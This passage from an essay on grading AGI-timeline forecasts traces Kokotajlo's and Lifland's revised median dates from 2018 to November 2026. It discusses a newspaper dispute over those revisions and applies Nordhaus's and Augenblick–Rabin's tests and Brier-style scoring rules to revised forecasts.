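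Finally, scoring a forecast under both the old and new definitions shows how much the change in definition affects the grade. Suppose that at the end of 2026, AI working alone could keep the leading company at 65% of its current speed, while the humans working alone could keep it at 59%. Cotra's January milestone would not have arrived, so her 10% would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but parity would have arrived, and the same 10% would score 0.81 against it. Only the first score fairly grades what she predicted in January, but readers who know her work through the later term would need to see both.

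## Revised dates and how to test them

Good forecasters change their dates when the evidence changes, and sometimes they have to change them just because the event hasn't happened yet. The forecaster in the earlier example had a median year of 2029 and gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. If 2027 ends without AGI, 75% of the original probability is left. The chance for 2028 becomes 15/75, or 20%, and the chance for 2029 becomes 12/75, or 16%. Together they give only a 36% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, so the median moves into the 2030s. This revision follows arithmetically from the original forecast, though a critic might complain that the forecaster keeps pushing the date back.

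A revision is more suspicious if outsiders could have predicted it from earlier revisions, if the forecaster gives no reason for it, or if the new date replaces the old one so that nobody can score the original. Kokotajlo and Lifland are a good case to examine because they have revised their medians often and mostly in public.

### The record from 2018 to November 2026

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of both men's median dates for AGI, and later updates extend it. A year given without a month counts as the middle of that year. The table names the milestone wherever the original statement was about something other than AGI.

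| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070, inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050, inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 | No record for AGI |
| November 2020 | 2030, for a "point of no return" | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060, for transformative AI |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| November 2023 | 2027, for automating 99% of remote jobs | |
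| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028, for the intelligence explosion | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 (automated coder: mid-2028) | About mid-2033 (automated coder: mid-2030) |
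| August 2026 | November 2027, for an automated coder | January 2030, for an automated coder |
| November 2026 | In 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher | In 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher |

The dates for April 2026 are approximate because the AI Futures Project said only that both AGI medians had moved earlier by about 1.5 years. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then most of the way back in less than two years.

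The forecasters gave reasons for most of their recent revisions. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 in February 2025 because an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic convinced him, though he suspected that a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, had shaped his intuitions. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 that July after corrections to the group's forecasting model and a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. For its April 2026 revision, the group cited new test results, a faster estimated growth rate for coding time horizons and the rapid spread of coding agents.

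Some of the older revisions have no such explanation. Lifland made his largest move, from 2050 to 2038, some time between July 2022 and January 2024, and he writes that he forgets exactly why. He guesses that AI had progressed faster than he expected. He has also forgotten why he moved from 2038 to 2035, though he suspects that spending time with people who had shorter timelines was part of the reason. A grader therefore can't tell whether he was responding to evidence or to the people around him.

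It also helps to compare a revision with the forecaster's uncertainty. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. His median had moved about half a year since April, which is small compared with that 43-year range. Kokotajlo's range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030, so his move of about seven months was much larger relative to his uncertainty.

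### The newspaper dispute of January 2026

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had pushed back their predicted dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a revised "doom timeline" and said the forecasters, who had first predicted superintelligence and autonomous coding by 2027, now expected autonomous coding in the 2030s. eWeek covered the same change under an optimistic headline, *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026).

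The AI Futures Project objected that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared two different kinds of number. The old date, 2027, was the most likely year (the mode), while the new one was the output of the group's latest model with every setting at its median. The *Post* had also used Kokotajlo's new medians. The group's website also showed results for Lifland's settings by default, and all four newspapers had presented these as Kokotajlo's view. That probably explains the *Independent*'s "2030s", since Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder was late 2029.

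The mistake makes the revisions look larger than they were. Going from the modal year of 2027 to Kokotajlo's median of December 2030 looks like a delay of about 3.5 years, but his median had moved by only 2.5 years. Comparing 2027 with Lifland's median of January 2035 gives a delay of 7.5 years, but his median had moved by 3.5 years.

The output of a model with median settings isn't a median either. Suppose AGI requires two independent advances, each with a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030. A model with both dates set to their medians gives the end of 2030, but the chance that both have happened by then is only 25%, so the true median is later.

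The newspapers were right that the forecasters now expected AGI later. Kokotajlo had said in November that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group also accepted part of the blame, writing that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". A journalist looking for a number from April 2025 would have found the one in the title. After the articles appeared, the group changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. This will prevent the same confusion, but anyone who checks the articles against the website now will see different numbers from the ones the journalists saw.

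### Nordhaus's test

Economists have found ways to check a series of forecast revisions before the outcome is known. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it reflects all the information available at the time. The weakest version of this requirement covers only the forecaster's own past forecasts. Under this version, each revision should be uncorrelated with earlier ones, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now.

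Suppose new evidence justifies cutting a probability from 40% to 20%, but a cautious forecaster moves only half the remaining distance each month. The published figures are 40%, 30%, 25% and 22.5%. After the first cut, any reader can predict another. Professional forecasters often seem to do this. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests.

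We can apply a crude version to the table by looking only at the direction of each change. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier four times, later four times, and then earlier three times. Lifland's moved earlier five times, later twice, and then earlier four times. (The two November moves count as earlier because a superhuman AI researcher is at least as hard to build as an automated coder.) Each man made 11 revisions and changed direction twice, so eight of his last ten revisions went the same way as the one before. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, a record at least that consistent would happen about 5% of the time.

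This is some evidence that they revise in instalments, but it's weaker than 5% suggests. The two records are far from independent, because the two men work together and read the same news. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes similar swings among experts generally, who were skeptical of short timelines for a period in 2025 and then suddenly turned toward expecting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. Some of Kokotajlo's early moves are between dates for different milestones. One of Lifland's is probably an artifact, since going from "2035" to "January 2035" counts as half a year earlier only because a bare year is treated as mid-year. And medians drift later whenever time passes without the event, which creates some runs of later dates even for a perfect forecaster.

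The pattern would also have been hard to exploit. A reader who noticed in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later four times in a row would have expected a fifth delay, but in April he moved it earlier by a year and a half. The group noted in that update's subtitle that it had said it would update in both directions.

Mowshowitz made a stronger accusation about the November revision, which followed METR's report on Anthropic. In his view, people were correcting an earlier failure to update: "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." If he is right, the August forecasts were inefficient in Nordhaus's full sense, because they left out information that was already public. The accusation is easy to make in hindsight, but a grader could test it by asking outsiders to predict the new medians before each of the group's updates. If the outsiders' predictions were regularly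 closer than a prediction of no change, the forecasters would be updating too slowly.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test for a series of probabilities given to the same claim. The test is based on the idea that people who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up more certain. Someone who swings back and forth without becoming more certain has probably been reacting to noise.

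They measure the movement of a forecast by squaring each change and adding up the squares. The uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecast changes from p to p′, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

A rational forecaster at p expects the next probability to equal p on average, since otherwise they would already have changed their forecast. The average of p − p′ is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression. This means expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives.

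In an invented example, a forecaster puts the probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027 at 40% in April 2025, 15% in January 2026 and 50% in November 2026.

movement = (0.15 − 0.40)² + (0.50 − 0.15)² = 0.0625 + 0.1225 = 0.185

uncertainty at the start = 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24

uncertainty at the end = 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

The forecaster has moved by 0.185 while uncertainty has risen by 0.01, so movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.195. On average, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty.

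A rational forecaster could easily produce this series, even though it looks bad. Suppose that in January 2026 one important piece of news was still to come, and it would either raise the probability from 15% to 50% or rule the claim out. For 15% to be the right average, the increase must have a 30% chance.

| What the news does to the 15% | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
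|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it to 50% | 30% | 0.1225 | −0.1225 | 0.245 |
| Lowers it to 0% | 70% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | −0.105 |
| Average | | 0.0525 | 0.0525 | 0 |

The forecaster in the example simply got the less likely news. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much a single series of forecasts would have to move before we could call it irrational. Someone who starts at 40% should expect total movement of 0.24 by the time the answer is known. By their formula, a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.64. To reach that level, the forecaster in the example would have to swing between 15% and 50% more than 20 times. They think the true limit is lower, perhaps half as high, but even that is far above this forecaster's 0.185.

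A single series of forecasts can't fail the test for moving too little. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance over the next 24 months and lowers the figure slightly each month as nothing happens. By the deadline, the total movement is only about 0.007, although uncertainty has fallen by 0.24. The forecaster can still be rational, because if AGI had arrived, the probability would have jumped to 100% and produced a large movement. AI forecasts with deadlines often follow this pattern, so a grader who examines only the predictions that didn't come true will wrongly conclude that forecasters are too stubborn.

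The test needs many series to be useful. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take 17 series like the invented one, preferably about unrelated claims. They applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, so moving a lot seems to be a lasting habit. On the betting exchange Betfair, where many bettors together set the odds on sports events, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

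Too much movement can come from overreacting to news or from forgetting what one knew before. Too little can come from underreacting or from clinging to a first opinion. A forecaster can make both kinds of error at once. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, using an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An AI forecaster that did the same would move too far after every minor model release and not far enough after a major finding, and the two errors could cancel out in the total. The test also can't detect an error in a revision that starts from 50%. Because 2p − 1 is zero there, the next revision in the invented series will add nothing to the excess, however unjustified it is.

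Kokotajlo's and Lifland's records can't be tested this way as they stand, because they consist of dates rather than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values can't be tested without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. Repeated jumps from 0.01 to 0.99 and back are very unlikely for a probability, but could be normal for a quantity that might end up anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. AGI could arrive next year or never, so a swing of several years isn't obviously excessive. Another problem is that a median date should move later as time passes without the event.

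To use the test, a grader needs the probability of one fixed claim, such as AGI by the end of 2027, at every revision. The group has published full probability curves since January 2026, so a grader who saved them could read off these figures. But the claim would have changed in August, when the group began to assume that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption can raise the probability even when there is no news.

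### Scoring a forecast that has changed

When a forecaster has given several answers, the grader must decide which to score. The simplest options are to score only the first answer, score only the latest, or average all the scores, weighted by how long each answer stood.

To compare them, assume the grader follows the invented series from April 2025 to the end of December 2027. The 40% stood for nine months, the 15% for ten and the 50% for fourteen. A second forecaster, the late mover, said 5% for 32 months and then, after seeing what the AI companies were about to release, 99% for the last month. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

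| Version scored | Invented series, AGI arrives at the end of 2027 | Invented series, no AGI by then | Late mover, AGI arrives at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Latest only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Average over time | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.88 |

Scoring only the first version of a forecast rewards foresight. It is the fairest way to compare forecasts made on the same day, but it ignores later improvements and gives forecasters no reason to keep learning.

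Scoring only the latest version of a forecast rewards waiting. The late mover gets an almost perfect score even though its forecast would have misled readers for more than two and a half years. Forecasters can also erase a bad prediction by revising it just before the deadline.

Averaging scores over time rewards forecasters for being right early and for changing their minds promptly when they are wrong. The average remains a proper scoring rule as long as the grader fixes the total period in advance, because reporting true beliefs then gives the best expected score at every moment. Dividing by the time the question stayed open instead would bring back the incentive to exaggerate that Sempere and Lawsen found. The grader also needs a rule for the time between published forecasts. If the last published figure stands, a forecaster who changes their mind in January but doesn't publish until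 April will be scored on the old figure for three months, which is reasonable if readers were still relying on it.

The average also shows whether the revisions helped. Someone who had said 40% throughout would score 0.36 if AGI arrived and 0.16 if it didn't, so revising barely improved the example forecaster's score in one case and worsened it in the other.

When a forecaster changes a probability from p to p′, they should expect, given their new belief, to improve their Brier score by exactly (p′ − p)². Augenblick and Rabin's movement measure adds up these squares, so it equals the total improvement the forecaster expected from revising. In the example, that total was 0.185, but going from the first version to the last improves the score by only 0.11 if AGI arrives and worsens it by 0.09 if it doesn't. When large swings end near where they began, the actual improvement is always smaller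 than the expected total, because at least one swing must have moved the forecast away from the outcome.

When a forecaster has published only medians, a grader can score each one by the number of years between it and the actual date. This absolute error suits a median, though it is a bad way to score a probability. Naming a slightly later date reduces the error if the event comes after that date and increases it by the same amount if the event comes before. A forecaster therefore does best by naming the median, the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after. The grader also needs a latest date, such as 2100, to stand in for "never".

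The next table applies this to the real medians from April 2025 to April 2026, for two imaginary arrival dates.

| Version scored | Kokotajlo's error, AGI in mid-2028 | Lifland's error, AGI in mid-2028 | Kokotajlo's error, AGI in mid-2033 | Lifland's error, AGI in mid-2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 0 years | 3 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| April 2026 | 1 year | 5 years | 4 years | 0 years |
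| Average over the 12 months | 1.3 years | 5.2 years | 3.7 years | 1.2 years |

Under every rule, Kokotajlo is ahead if AGI comes in 2028 and Lifland is ahead if it comes in 2033. Whether the year's revisions improved their scores depends on the rule. If AGI comes in 2028, both men would have scored better by keeping their April 2025 dates.

### The date on the published story

None of these revisions changes the date in *AI 2027*. Its superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, and a grader should score that claim against March 2027 even if every author has since changed their forecast. Otherwise, authors could avoid ever missing a headline deadline by announcing a later median the week before. Readers in 2025 made plans using the published date, so the score should measure how accurate that date was.

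The scenario's dates were separate from its authors' own forecasts from the start, since Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared. A grader can keep one record of the scenario with its April 2025 dates and another for each author, listing each revised forecast and the day it replaced the previous one. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this with their own pace estimate, leaving February's 65% in place and adding July's 75% in a note below it.

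Keeping separate records also prevents critics from declaring a miss too soon. In January 2026, the authors' later medians made the story seem less likely to come true, but its superhuman coders weren't due for another 14 months and nothing had yet refuted it. By November they had published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. If they are right, the story will deserve credit for a date published in April 2025. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own records will still include the months when their medians for AGI were in the 2030s.
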